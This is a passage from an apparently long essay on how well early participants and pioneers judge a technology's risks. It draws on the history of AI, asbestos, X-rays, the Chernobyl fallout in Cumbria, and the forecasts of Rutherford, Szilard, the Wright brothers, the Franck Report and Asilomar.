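| Programs cannot pick out what matters in a problem | Largely held for rules that people wrote by hand | Overturned by systems that learn from examples |
| Major progress in these areas needs a different kind of computer | Nobody could test it | Overturned: these systems run on digital computers |
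| Early success in AI leads to unexpected difficulty | Held | Held for decades, but did not mean that progress would stop |

Dreyfus's doubts about computer chess were soon challenged when a program from MIT beat him in 1967. Deep Blue later won by examining around 200 million positions a second, without a human player's sense of the board. Dreyfus was right that people don't play chess that way, but a machine didn't have to play like a person to win. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, a rebuttal by an AI researcher at MIT, mocked Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. Papert accused him of concluding that no algorithm existed because he couldn't imagine how one could work.

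Dreyfus's defenders could reply that later researchers succeeded by supplying what he thought the old programs lacked. AlphaZero, a 2017 program that taught itself chess, examined about a thousandth as many positions per second as the best conventional program, because it had learned which moves were worth examining. Dreyfus had also written that the only existing prototype for the machine he had in mind was the human brain, and the artificial neural networks behind AlphaZero and language models are loosely modelled on the brain. This defence supports his diagnosis of the old programs but not his claim about digital computers. His defenders also cannot easily argue that modern systems only imitate understanding, because he had said the question was whether computers could exhibit simple intelligent behaviour, such as playing games and reading sentences.

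The insiders' predictions look better over sixty years than they did over ten. Simon's chess prediction came true after 40 years. In 1976, nine years after his deadline for an important new theorem, two mathematicians used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. They devised the proof themselves and used the computer to check its many cases, so the result only partly matched his prediction. Although Dreyfus predicted the next decade much better than Simon did, Simon had the better idea of what computers would eventually do.

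The Dartmouth organisers were also partly right about how AI would be built. Their proposal listed networks of artificial neurons among its topics, though it did not single them out as the approach that would succeed. The organisers hoped to describe intelligence precisely, but engineers build language models by training them on examples, without writing down the rules of English.

Early AI researchers' knowledge of the tasks has therefore remained more useful than their knowledge of the programs. They discovered that ordinary language depends heavily on context and that success on easy cases is weak evidence of success on hard ones, and both lessons still help in testing new systems. Their programs broke down outside a narrow range of problems, but that experience is a poor guide to what a system with a different design can do or how much harm it could cause.

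### Collingridge's dilemma

Early experience with a technology can go out of date, but waiting until the technology matures before deciding how to control it also causes problems, as David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology while it is young, but they cannot foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, the technology is so entangled with the rest of society that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on motor cars in the early twentieth century, which thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from unsurfaced roads.

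The internet fits the second half of the dilemma well. McKenzie told Xconomy that the ARPANET's builders thought they were making a prototype and that someone would surely learn from their mistakes and build another network later. Instead, other people built on the prototype. Engineers published a replacement for the short addresses in the 1990s, but the old ones were still in wide use thirty years later because so much equipment depended on them.

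Metcalfe foresaw the password problem in 1973, and Clark and his colleagues foresaw misbehaving computers, but knowing about a danger did not make it worth preventing at the time. Encryption equipment was expensive in the early years, and because the method was built into the hardware, everyone had to agree on the same one. Cerf has said, according to SC Magazine, that encryption might have made the early network too difficult for people to adopt. Clark makes a similar point about email. Its designers could have required an introduction before one person wrote to another, which would have kept out most junk mail but also welcome messages from strangers. Even with perfect foresight, the designers might not have chosen a safer but more restrictive internet.

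Collingridge advised relying less on prediction and favoring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct cheaply. Early builders can help with this even if they are poor judges of harm, because they know which parts of a design other people are starting to build on, and therefore which decisions will soon be hard to reverse. An engineer in 1975 with no idea what people would use the internet for could still have pointed out that every connected computer would depend on the address format.

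### Do early participants cling to their first beliefs?

An early participant who noticed these changes could revise their view of the risks, but many people suspect that pioneers don't. The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth prevails less because its opponents are convinced than because they eventually die. Researchers have tested parts of this idea, though not on pioneers' judgements of risk.

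In 1978 David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond published a study of how British scientists responded to Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* in the decade after it appeared in 1859. Scientists who still rejected evolution at the end of the decade were older on average than those who had accepted it. But age explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in acceptance, and among scientists who changed their minds, the older ones were about as quick as the younger. The study covers one theory in one country, and it measured whether scientists accepted that species evolve, not whether they accepted Darwin's explanation. Age is also only a rough stand-in for early exposure, because older scientists had not necessarily founded the ideas that Darwin threatened.

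Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who had died while still active in research with similar fields whose leaders had lived. After a death, the leader's collaborators published much less in the field, while other scientists published about 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were unusually likely to become highly cited.

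This result fits Planck's remark, but it only shows who entered a field. The dead scientists might have welcomed the new ideas. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that leaders had used control over funding or journals to keep rivals out, and they suggest that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a field's leader. A famous pioneer could therefore keep other views out of a debate about risk without being stubborn, if people who hold those views hesitate to speak.

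In a 2010 paper, the management researcher Erik Dane proposed that expertise can make people less flexible, an effect he called cognitive entrenchment. As people gain expertise, their ideas about how a subject fits together become more stable, which helps with familiar problems but can make it harder to adapt when the rules change. Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had found something similar in experiments with the card game bridge, where changing a basic rule about who leads the next round initially hurt experts' play more than novices'. Dane's paper presents a theory for others to test, and he did not think entrenchment was inevitable. He proposed that experts stay more flexible if they work in a changing environment or pay attention to subjects outside their own.

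Clark's career is consistent with that proposal, though it is only one case. He left security out of his list in 1988, but he stayed with the network as it changed, and by 1992 he was showing internet engineers a slide that called security "a CRITICAL problem". To look for the same shift in other pioneers, a listener can compare what they wrote in the early years with what they say now. If a pioneer's estimate of the danger is the same even though the scale, the users and the design have all changed, the listener can ask which of those changes the pioneer has considered.

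## Harms first noticed by workers, users and neighbours

Many of the people who encounter a technology early are workers, users or neighbours who did not design it and profit little from it, and sometimes it injures them. The knowledge they gain is called lived experience, and the best evidence for its value comes from hazards they noticed long before governments acted. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a 2001 collection of case histories, includes several of these hazards, of which asbestos is probably the best known.

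### A century of warnings about asbestos

Companies began mining asbestos in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers were using it in more than 100 products. In *Asbestos*, a chapter of the 2001 collection, Gee and Greenberg describe how Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported in 1898 that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs. A government doctor had put the dust under a microscope and found sharp, glass-like particles. Deane had no medical training, but she visited factories and could see how much dust hung in the air.

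The next year a London doctor, Montague Murray, examined a 33-year-old man with lung disease who had worked with asbestos for about 14 years. The man said that he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom when he started, and that the others had died at around 30. Murray repeated this to a government inquiry in 1906. He added that factories now reportedly took more trouble over dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the nine deaths, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. In the same year a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked in asbestos textile mills, but the report had little effect.

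Britain did not start a proper survey until 1928. Its investigators examined 363 asbestos workers and found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66 per cent of those who had worked in the job for at least 20 years and in none of those who had worked in it for less than four. The first dust regulations followed in 1931, 33 years after Deane's report. Inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1968, and the government adopted a complete ban only in 1998.

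The historian Peter Bartrip argues in *Too little, too late?* (1998) that this account overstates the early warnings. He says they were isolated remarks, connected only in hindsight, and that no compelling medical evidence existed until the late 1920s. He has a point, since Deane's report could not show how many workers would die. But by 1918 some insurers in the United States and Canada had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers. Deane had also explained what kind of mortality statistics would settle the question. Her report was too weak to justify a ban, but it was a good reason to carry out the 1928 survey 30 years sooner.

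Deane also saw why workers' impressions could be misleading. She wrote that every unhealthy trade has some old workers who seem to thrive in it, because they are the ones who survived. When Gee visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union adviser, workers told him about pensioners who had spent decades in the factory and still came to the annual party. Current workers seldom thought of those who had died.

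It also mattered which workers people listened to. The 1931 rules covered only parts of the manufacturing process, although people who installed asbestos often breathed more dust than people who made it. In the 1960s the American doctor Irving Selikoff asked a manufacturer for its records but could not get them, so he used a trade union's. He found that 339 of 392 insulation workers with at least 20 years of exposure had asbestosis.

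### Burns and cancers from X-rays

X-rays injured people much faster than asbestos did. Wilhelm Röntgen announced their discovery at the end of 1895, and within months experimenters were reporting burns and hair loss. At Vanderbilt University, a man lost a patch of hair three weeks after colleagues tried to X-ray his skull. Some people blamed electricity or chemicals for such injuries, so the American engineer Elihu Thomson exposed his left little finger to an X-ray tube. The finger swelled and blistered, and he published a warning in 1896.

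Some users took precautions, but many went on testing their X-ray tubes by looking at the bones of their own hands. Clarence Dally, who did this kind of work for Thomas Edison, developed burns and then cancer, and died in 1904. The first international recommendations on protection came in 1928, and the first international dose limit in 1934. Specialists based the early limits on the dose that reddened skin, which was the harm they could see.

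Doctors soon recognised cancers that grew in skin burned by X-rays, and a German doctor described one in 1902. Cancers deeper in the body were much harder to link to X-rays because they appeared years later and looked like cancers with other causes. In 1981 Peter Smith and Richard Doll reported that British radiologists who had entered the profession before 1921 had a cancer death rate 75 per cent higher than that of other doctors. They could establish this only by tracing the radiologists' deaths over decades. A later study followed about 105,000 people from Hiroshima and Nagasaki and attributed about 850 tumours to radiation from the atomic bombs. Doctors could not have identified which tumours these were, though they made up roughly one in nine of those among people who had received more than a very small dose.

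A few injured hands were enough to reveal X-ray burns, but a small increase in a disease that people already get is much harder to notice. Suppose 5 per cent of people get a certain cancer anyway, and a technology raises this to 6 per cent. A group of 200 factory workers would have, on average, 12 cases instead of 10, spread over decades, and nobody there could notice the extra two. Researchers would need to follow about 8,000 exposed people and 8,000 others to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase.

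People can still notice a harm that takes years to appear. Asbestosis took years to develop, but it was so common that workers saw it in their workmates. Mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, typically appears about 40 years after exposure to asbestos, but it is normally so rare that a small cluster stands out. In 1955 Dr Sleggs, who worked near South Africa's asbestos mines, noticed several cases and sent some to a pathologist, Dr Wagner. They asked families and workmates about the patients' lives and found earlier exposure to asbestos in 45 of 47 cases. Some of the patients had never worked with asbestos but had played on waste dumps as children.

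| Harm | Usual delay | What made it noticeable | Who connected it with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray burns | Days or weeks | Visible on the exposed skin | The people who got burned |
| Asbestosis | Ten years or more | Common among workmates | Workers, inspectors and local doctors |
| Mesothelioma | About 40 years | Very rare elsewhere | A local doctor and a pathologist |
| Lung cancer from asbestos | 20 to 25 years | Little, as other people get it too | Doctors comparing cases, then a statistical study |
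| Internal tumours from radiation | Often decades | Little | Researchers comparing large groups |

The lung cancer case allows a fairly direct comparison between an insider and a statistician. The doctor employed by Turner Brothers, a British asbestos company, looked for extra lung cancer around its Rochdale factory three times and found none. He admitted he knew nothing about statistics. The company then asked Doll to study the same workforce, and in 1955 he reported that people with at least 20 years of exposure had ten times the expected risk. The directors tried to stop him from publishing this finding.

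### Sheep farmers after Chernobyl

In May 1986 thunderstorms washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl reactor accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. Government scientists said there would be no effects. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in the affected areas, which officials expected to last three weeks. After three weeks, they extended the ban indefinitely. For *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992), the sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed hill farmers about what had gone wrong.

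The three-week forecast failed because of soil chemistry. Scientists had studied caesium in alkaline clay, which binds it and keeps it out of plants. From this they assumed, without checking whether the different soil in the Cumbrian hills mattered, that sheep there would eat the contaminated grass once and the problem would then fade. But the hills have acid, peaty soil, in which caesium stays mobile. Roots took it up into new grass, the sheep ate that grass, and the cycle repeated.

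It would make a better story if the farmers had spotted this mistake, but nothing in Wynne's account suggests that they did. It came to light over two years as contamination stayed high. Some ecologists told Wynne afterwards that they had known about the problem and had warned the government, which would mean that officials had overlooked other specialists. The farmers' knowledge was about sheep and grass:

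| Question | Officials' view | Farmers' view | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long will the restrictions last? | Three weeks | No clear forecast, but growing distrust | The last ones in Britain ended in 2012 |
| Can lambs wait on cleaner valley grass? | Yes | No, they would strip it within days | The valleys had too little grass |
| Can researchers test a treatment on fenced-in hill sheep? | Yes | No, the sheep would lose condition | The researchers abandoned the experiment |
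| Where did the caesium come from? | Chernobyl | Many suspected the nearby Sellafield nuclear site | About half from Chernobyl, the rest from older sources |

The farmers were right about grazing, which they managed every year and where mistakes soon cost them money. Officials ignored them, and some farmers who followed official advice to hold on to their lambs ran up extra costs and lost their right to compensation.

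Both sides were partly right about the source of the caesium. The worst contamination formed a crescent near Sellafield, where a reactor fire in 1957 had spread radioactive material over much the same hills. Scientists replied that they could identify Chernobyl's caesium by its ratio of two isotopes, one of which decays much faster than the other. Chernobyl's fresh fallout had about twice as much of the slower-decaying isotope as the faster one, and Sellafield's older material had about ten times as much. The scientists were right that Chernobyl had added a great deal, but they later accepted that about half of the caesium had come from elsewhere, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. Nobody could have worked out these shares by looking at the hills, though some farmers thought the steam from Sellafield's cooling towers revealed the source. The farmers' question to the ministry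 about how much caesium had been on the hilltops before Chernobyl was a very good one, but the ministry sent them no hilltop measurements from that time.

Wynne interprets the dispute as a clash between two groups defending their social identities. *Woolly thinking in the field*, a review in Times Higher Education, doubted whether this interpretation added much. The facts about the grass and the fences do not depend on it. However, Wynne also co-edited the 2001 *Late lessons* volume, so his study and that volume are not independent arguments for listening to local people.

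### Getting used to a danger

Long experience could make people worse witnesses to a technology's risks if they become comfortable with whatever they use every day. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on scales such as how new, dreadful and well understood they were. In one comparison of 30 hazards, members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, ranked nuclear power as the riskiest and X-rays 22nd, while specialists in risk assessment ranked nuclear power 20th and X-rays seventh. Most of the League's members had presumably had an X-ray, and few had been inside a nuclear plant.

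This is weaker evidence of complacency than it looks. In Slovic's studies, dread was much more closely related to perceived risk than unfamiliarity was. The studies mostly compared one hazard with another, rather than long-time users of a technology with people who had never used it, so they cannot show that using X-rays makes anyone less afraid of them. The specialists' rankings closely followed expected deaths per year, while other people also cared about the chance of a catastrophe, so the League's members were not simply mistaken. Still, if familiarity reduces worry even slightly, a listener should take more notice when a long-time user is alarmed than when one is relaxed.

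*The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not simply rise with closeness to it either. In the sociologist's earlier study of guidance systems for American nuclear missiles, the people who produced the accuracy data knew how many assumptions had gone into it, and opponents of the missiles doubted their accuracy for other reasons. The most certain people were those in between, who were committed to the missiles and relied on the data but had not helped produce it. On a graph of uncertainty against distance, this middle group sits in a trough.

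An executive or investor who was around in a technology's first years may well belong in the trough, even though the public thinks of them as an insider. People can also leave it. The Cumbrian farmers saw scientists' measurements up close when inspectors tested their sheep. One farmer watched an inspector fail 13 or 14 animals, then retest them and fail only three. After that, he had more doubts about official figures.

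MacKenzie's diagram is a rough sketch, and the anthropologist Myanna Lahsen found exceptions to it among climate scientists. Many of the people who built climate models also used them, so producers and users were hard to tell apart. Some users also saw the models' shortcomings better than the builders did. *Truth Machines* (2006), a post on Climate Audit, a blog critical of climate research, includes one user's complaint that the builders had closed themselves off from outside ideas. Builders may know most of the assumptions in their work but still be reluctant to hear which ones have failed.

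### The warnings nobody remembers

Historians write about Lucy Deane because asbestos turned out to be deadly. If another inspector in 1898 warned about a dust that proved harmless, few people would have reason to look up the report. As in the earlier example of 200 products, we would need to count the false alarms too.

The second volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) acknowledges that most of its cases are "false negatives", meaning real dangers that authorities failed to act on, so it includes a review of alleged false alarms. For that review, *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases in which someone had claimed that regulators overreacted. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if regulators had acted and later evidence gave at least "high confidence",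 or 67 per cent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

Only four cases passed:

- mass vaccination in the United States against a swine flu epidemic that never came, in 1976
- restrictions on the sweetener saccharin
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against a disease of maize, southern corn leaf blight

According to Hansen and Tickner, about a third of the 88 cases were real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Most of the rest were alarms that had never led to regulation, or cases where reducing one risk had increased another. They concluded that false alarms are rare compared with missed dangers.

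Louis Anthony Cox had already criticised the original version of the review, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives* (2007), he objected that it labelled risks as real on poor grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values and disputed statistical associations as proof of cause. Such criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, which might explain why the review found so few false alarms. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complained in an article for the Cambridge Network that the definition was too narrow and that the 2013 volume was highly political.

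The third of the cases that were still unsettled could also change the result. One was the fear that mobile phones cause brain tumours, but a 2024 review for the World Health Organization found no link, even among people who had used phones for ten years or more.

Even if every classification were correct, we could not use the review to judge how far to trust a worker's warning. Hansen and Tickner started from cases that critics had called overreactions, not from a sample of all warnings. They also included only cases where governments acted, which left out baseless warnings that officials ignored. Nobody seems to have collected the warnings that workers, users and neighbours gave about many technologies, both true and false, and followed them up. Without such a collection, we don't know how often these people have been wrong, though they have sometimes been decades ahead of the authorities.

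Workers, users and neighbours have sometimes been wrong, even about things that happened in front of them. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, based partly on what parents remembered. Hansen and Tickner list this as an alarm that never led to regulation, so it is not one of their four. Many parents had really seen the first signs of autism soon after a vaccination, but those signs often become noticeable at about the age when children receive the vaccine. If 600,000 children a year are vaccinated soon after their first birthday, 1 in 100 is autistic, and parents first notice the signs at a random point in the following 12 months, 500 families a year will notice them within a month of the vaccination by chance. A Danish study of more than 650,000 children found no higher rate of autism among those who had received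 the vaccine.

The same kind of calculation makes the account given by Murray's patient look much more convincing. If each of his nine workmates had a 10 per cent chance of dying from ordinary causes during those 14 years, and their deaths were independent, the chance of losing all nine was one in a billion. But the deaths might not have been independent, because tuberculosis could have spread through the room. Murray also had only his patient's word that the deaths had happened. An inspector could have checked this using the factory's wage books and the local register of deaths.

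## Famous warnings and dismissals by pioneers

Arguments about whether to trust pioneers often rely on a few famous stories, in which a great scientist dismisses a technology just before it arrives or a scientist sees a danger that everyone else has missed. Documents from the time show that most of these stories are more complicated. It also matters whether the person was predicting feasibility (whether something was possible at all), timing or social effects.

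### Rutherford's "moonshine"

In September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Nine years later, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago started the first nuclear reactor.

Rutherford probably knew more about the nucleus than anyone else alive. The year before his speech, John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had split lithium nuclei at his Cambridge laboratory by firing protons at them. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, explain that this was useless as a source of power because each split released about 17 million electronvolts of energy, but only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. With protons of one million electronvolts, the experimenters put in about six million times as much energy as they got out.

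*Advent calendar #23* (2011), a post on the physics blog Backreaction, quotes the report in The Times in which Rutherford called this method "very poor and inefficient". He was right about that, and no power station works this way today.

Accounts differ on how broadly Ernest Rutherford meant to dismiss atomic power. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, says he called any hope of power from transforming atoms "the merest moonshine". In a version that Badash and colleagues quote, he limited the claim to the means and knowledge of the time. The editors of Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968) quote a biography in which he went much further, saying atomic energy was unlikely ever to have commercial value.

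By January 1936 Rutherford was more open to the idea. He told a public audience that slow neutrons were extraordinarily good at transforming nuclei, which opened up new possibilities if someone could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. Uranium fission later provided one, because a uranium nucleus that absorbs a neutron can split and release more neutrons. But nobody knew about fission until December 1938, a year after Rutherford's death. Badash and colleagues found that even the optimists of the previous four decades had expected improvements to known processes, not fission. Rutherford's experience helped him judge the processes he knew, but he could not use it to assess one that nobody had discovered.

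The historian John Jenkin has suggested that Rutherford saw the possibility of a terrible weapon and deliberately played it down. Around 1930, Rutherford told a senior defence official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. But the 1936 lecture makes the theory hard to believe, since someone trying to hide the danger would hardly have drawn public attention to slow neutrons.

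### Szilard's chain reaction

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about Rutherford's speech in a London newspaper. While crossing a street, he realised that if an element gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed, a large enough mass of it could sustain a chain reaction. One split would cause two, then four, then eight. If no neutrons were lost, about 80 doublings would split most of the nuclei in a kilogram of uranium.

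Szilard had not worked in nuclear physics. OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a US government history, credits his idea to the discovery of the neutron the year before, which any physicist could have read about. He had also read an H. G. Wells novel in which atomic bombs destroy the world's cities, but had taken it as fiction. So the most famous early warning about atomic weapons came from a newcomer, and the person with the most early exposure dismissed the technology behind those weapons.

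Szilard was right about the mechanism but wrong about the element. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published mass of helium was wrong. In 1934 he applied for a patent on the chain reaction, and he later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After beryllium and then indium failed, he gave up, and on 21 December 1938 he asked the Admiralty to withdraw the patent application. Anyone comparing his forecast with Rutherford's that Christmas would probably have thought Rutherford's was more accurate. But two chemists in Berlin found evidence of fission that same month, and Szilard cancelled his request after hearing about it in January.

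Early in 1939 Szilard urged Fermi to keep research on chain reactions secret. Fermi's first response was "Nuts!" According to Szilard, Fermi explained that a chain reaction was a "remote possibility", and when the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, he said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Szilard and Fermi could have disagreed about what to do even if they had agreed on the probability. Szilard recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant taking precautions as if it were certain.

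Seeing the danger did not make Szilard good at predicting the details. In March 1939 he thought that one type of bomb would very likely be too heavy for an aeroplane. The next month, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued that nobody could build a bomb, because separating enough of the right kind of uranium would take the efforts of an entire country. In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a few kilograms would be enough, though others had expected to need tons. Bohr was still roughly right about the effort, on which the United States spent two billion dollars, but he had not expected a country to make it.

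### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

In November 1908 Wilbur Wright told the Aéro-Club de France that he had predicted to his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for 50 years. The brothers made their first powered flights in 1903. According to the version of his remarks on the website Great Aviation Quotes, he added that the shock had made him stop making any predictions.

Accounts of Wilbur Wright's remark about human flight differ. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, he predicted that people would fly one day but "not within our lifetime", while Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years". Both are later recollections, and in both Wilbur was wrong about timing but accepted that flight was feasible.

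The brothers knew a great deal about gliders by then, but they had just had a discouraging summer and came close to giving up. Their new glider had flown 389 feet, but its performance made them distrust the published figures for lift, so they decided to calculate their own. On 18 September 1901 Wilbur still gave a lecture to engineers in Chicago, *Some Aeronautical Experiments* (Wright, 1901), and that autumn the brothers tested model wings in a wind tunnel. They probably wouldn't have put in so much work if they had seriously expected to wait 50 years. The remark sounds more like frustration than a considered forecast.

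Wilbur was still making predictions in 1908, and at least one was successful. In a January letter, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1908), he predicted that governments would each spend many times $200,000 on flying machines within fifteen years. In 1917 the US Congress approved $640 million for military aviation in a single act.

The brothers did worse at predicting how people would use those machines. Orville wrote in 1917 that they had expected their invention to make further wars practically impossible. In a 1923 broadcast quoted by Today in Science History, he said that at the time of the first flight, nobody could have imagined that thousands of aircraft would be fighting within fifteen years.

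### The Franck Report

In June 1945, before the first test of an atomic bomb, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory that had done much of the research wrote to the US Secretary of War. James Franck, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist, chaired the group, which included Szilard. They urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before using it against Japan. They argued that a surprise attack would destroy the trust countries needed to agree on international control, and that without control an arms race would begin at once. They expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten years to draw level.

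The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, about four years after the first American test, and a two-stage hydrogen bomb in 1955. It still had far fewer weapons than the United States, but the forecast was close. The scientists were predicting timing and social effects, since they already had little doubt that the bomb would work.

Early exposure helped with part of this forecast. The Chicago scientists knew that the basic physics was public. Badash and colleagues describe how newspapers discussed uranium bombs throughout 1939, before wartime secrecy took hold. The scientists also knew that Soviet physicists could repeat the work. But General Leslie Groves, who also had early exposure because he ran the whole bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, partly because he believed it had little uranium. The Chicago group may also have been somewhat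 lucky, because Soviet spies inside the project supplied the design that the first Soviet bomb copied.

Nobody can test their other claim, that a demonstration would have improved the chances of avoiding an arms race. The Soviet bomb project had started in 1943. Other scientists with the same technical knowledge disagreed with Franck's group. Within days, a panel of Fermi, Robert Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton reported that they could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war. They added that scientists had "no claim to special competence" in the political and military problems of atomic power. Franck and his colleagues had also claimed no authority on policy. They wrote because secrecy had left very few others able to raise the issue.

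Jardine, in *A Point of View*, recalls growing up with a simpler version of Szilard's life, in which he foresaw the bomb, tried to prevent its use and then left physics on principle. She later learned that Groves had dismissed him as a security risk. She also notes that Szilard's two accounts of the London street differ on whether he had the idea on the day he read about Rutherford's speech or weeks later.

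### Asilomar and recombinant DNA

In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents. A colleague, Robert Pollack, asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers had found a simple way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria.

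In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They acknowledged that the risks were potential rather than demonstrated, so their request for a pause did not commit them to saying that harm was likely.

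About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated danger, for example by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the lab. The US government issued strict guidelines in 1976 and began relaxing them within a few years.

The molecular biologists at Asilomar knew how to move genes, but whether an altered bacterium could start an epidemic was largely a question for specialists in infectious disease. In 1977 a group of such specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. The strain survives poorly in the human gut, and causing disease takes many genes working together. In 1979 government researchers reported that they had tested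 another worry directly by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a tumour virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus.

Berg wrote in 2008 that, as far as anyone knew, no experiment with recombinant DNA had harmed public health. By the rule of three, a million experiments without harm would put the risk below about 3 in a million per experiment, provided people would have noticed any harm. The early precautions may have helped, but the safety record continued after governments relaxed them. The fears were not absurd, however. In 2001 Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive vaccine for mice reported that adding one gene to the mousepox virus made it kill mice that were normally resistant, including some they had vaccinated.

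The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda to concentrate the meeting on laboratory safety. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat, a secret weapons programme whose scientists later engineered antibiotic-resistant strains of dangerous bacteria. In his letter, Berg had asked researchers to avoid creating new antibiotic resistance in bacteria because it might be dangerous, which was why the Soviet scientists wanted it. In 2018 a Chinese researcher announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. The conference produced sensible rules for accidents, but the worst known misuse came from people who wanted dangerous organisms and had no reason to follow the rules.

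### The argument over these examples

The philosopher Toby Ord discusses the cases of Rutherford, Fermi and Wilbur Wright in *The Precipice*, a book about threats to humanity's survival. He concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we should become more sceptical of it but not bet our lives on them being right. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had earlier used the same cases in an essay arguing that people should not expect a clear, agreed signal before human-level AI arrives.

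Michael Aird, in *Failures in technology forecasting?*, largely agrees with their conclusions but thinks the examples are weaker than they look. Ord writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's speech, which makes the speech seem spectacularly ill-timed. But Ord's footnote says that the date is uncertain and that the speech provoked Szilard into looking for an answer. Aird thinks this makes the failure less surprising. A commenter replied that it makes technology look even less predictable, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to inspire the discovery. The provocation explains why the two events came so close together, but it does not make Rutherford's broader claim more accurate.

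Aird also points out that Fermi may have made no mistake, since things with a 10 per cent chance sometimes happen. Another commenter objected that a listener who hears "remote" when the expert means 10 per cent is no better off than one who hears a wrong forecast. Both points seem right. Fermi's judgement may have been sound, but the word "remote" could still have misled people who, unlike Rabi, did not ask for the number.

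Aird notes that Wright made the remark privately and might have misremembered it, embellished it or said it in frustration. Ord mentions a "staggering" list of scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away. Aird checked two quotations from a list that Yudkowsky had cited and found good support for only one.

Aird's strongest objection is about how people choose examples. If experts have dismissed 10,000 technologies and been right 99 per cent of the time, they have still made 100 mistakes, so a writer can easily find four. The writer could also find four if experts were nearly always wrong. The four examples are therefore almost no evidence of how often dismissals fail. They do show that the best-informed person in a field can be wrong, which is enough to support Ord's advice not to bet our lives on an expert's dismissal, but they don't show that such dismissals are usually worthless.

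In Muehlhauser's *Futurism's Track Record*, the researcher who evaluated Kahn and Wiener's forecasts gives his impression of many older predictions. He thinks that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become feasible, often expected it too soon, and had little ability to foresee long-term social consequences or which products would sell. Educated opinion in general, he thinks, badly underestimated what would become feasible. The cases in this section fit that pattern only in part:

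| Prediction | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rutherford, 1933: no useful power from atoms | Feasibility | Right about his method, wrong about others |
| Szilard, 1933: a chain reaction could work | Feasibility | Right, but with the wrong element at first |
| Wilbur Wright, 1901: no flight for 50 years | Timing | Far too late |
| Wilbur Wright, 1908: heavy government spending within 15 years | Timing and social effect | Right |
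| Franck group, 1945: an arms race, with rivals three or four years behind | Timing and social effect | Right |
| Berg and colleagues, 1974: altered bacteria might cause disease | Feasibility and harm | No known case |

Two of the successes concern social effects, where Muehlhauser would expect failure. They are weak evidence against his view, since he was generalising about futurists from many predictions, and this section includes these six because they are famous or complicate a famous story.

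### The predictions that people forget

People easily forget predictions about atomic energy, like warnings about factory dust, when no harm follows. The history by Badash and colleagues contains enough forgotten statements about atomic energy to fill in the rest of the picture:

| | Serious harm came | Serious harm did not come |
|---|---|---|
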